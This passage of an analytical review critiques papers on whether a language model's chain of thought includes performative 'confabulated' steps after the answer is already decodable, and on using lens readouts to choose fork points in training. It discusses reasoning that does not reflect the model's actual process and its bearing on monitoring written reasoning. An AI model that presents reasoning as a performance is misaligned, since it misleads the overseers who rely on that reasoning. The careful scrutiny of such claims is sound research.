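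Agreement between the logit lens and a tuned lens was at least 99.2 percent, but that figure also means little without knowing how often each lens found the answer. Two unrelated readouts that each found it on a random 0.4 percent of steps would agree 99.2 percent of the time. The tuned lens differs from the logit lens only by its trained maps. Li and colleagues trained those maps on only 30 examples, so if training started from the identity, the tuned lens may have stayed close to the logit lens.

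Agreement between two readouts can show that a result doesn't depend on the parts in which they differ. This evidence is stronger if their errors are independent. Patchscopes is therefore the better check, because it runs the state through the model's own later layers. But if a state contains an answer that the model isn't using, both readouts may recover it, and their agreement would not be evidence that the model believes it.

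### Performative reasoning without "belief"

Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker than it looks. In a sample of 1,704 confabulated steps, the model never changed the answer it had committed to, and Li and colleagues argue that real checking would sometimes have changed it. But they define confabulated steps as ones where the answer's probability hardly moves, which excludes any step where checking overturned the answer.

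They also removed the answer token's direction from the state, which changed whether the final answer was correct in up to 55 percent of cases, though that highest figure comes from only 20 questions. They tried several strengths and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. At the greatest strength, the edit reverses the component and makes it nine times as large, rather than just removing it. Some of the edited models repeated fragments of the answer word, so part of the effect may come from damage to the model's processing.

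Their best evidence doesn't depend on what the lens measures. When they replaced the text of confabulated steps, final accuracy changed by only −0.002, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the reasoning off at a confabulated step also gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. This second result is less clear, because confabulated steps may tend to come late, in which case cutting there leaves more of the reasoning in place.

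If the paper said "decodable answer" instead of "belief", its finding would be that the correct answer can often be decoded before the text states it, and that the model doesn't need some of the later text to reach its answer. This would still be useful to people who monitor written reasoning, but the paper could no longer claim that the model had made up its mind and that the rest was a performance. The difference matters in one of the paper's own examples, a mathematics problem whose answer is 16. The lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00 after the step that derived the bound of 16, and 1.00 only after the step that stated the answer. The paper acknowledges that the lens may capture "answer-token commitment rather than solution knowledge".

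### Splitting solutions where the readout shifts

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* depends much less on the word "belief", because it uses its "belief" signals only to decide where to split a worked solution. These signals include the logit lens, a direction fitted in advance, and the answer the model gives when interrupted. The interrupted answer measures behaviour, so it is closest to the interpretationist view.

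Before any training, the researchers estimated the chance of eventual success at up to 128 points in each solution by completing it 16 times from each point. They then used each method to pick ten points and measured how well straight lines between those points reproduced the full curve of estimates. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the average error was 4.168 for random points, 4.061 for the lens and 2.874 for the best possible choice. The lens closed only about 8 percent of the gap between the random and best possible choices. A standard measure of uncertainty about the next token closed about 5 percent, and the fitted direction, which did best, closed about 13 percent.

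Even this small advantage may have helped in training. The table compares accuracy, in percent, after training with splits chosen by the lens and by the better of two standard methods, which split at the midpoint or where the next token is most uncertain:

| Model | Mathematics, lens | Mathematics, best standard method | Code, lens | Code, best standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 22.2 | 20.7 | 31.5 | 31.0 |
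| Nemotron-9B | 45.1 | 40.9 | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.6 | 28.7 | 31.4 | 31.8 |

The lens did better on mathematics for all three models, but on code for only one. If the paper said "decodable answer" throughout, it would lose the explanation in its title, but its method and results would stay the same. The paper already distinguishes the value of an answer that the model is forced to give now from the model's chance of success if it keeps reasoning. A model that would answer wrongly when interrupted may still be likely to get the problem right, so a shift in the forced answer needn't be a change of mind.
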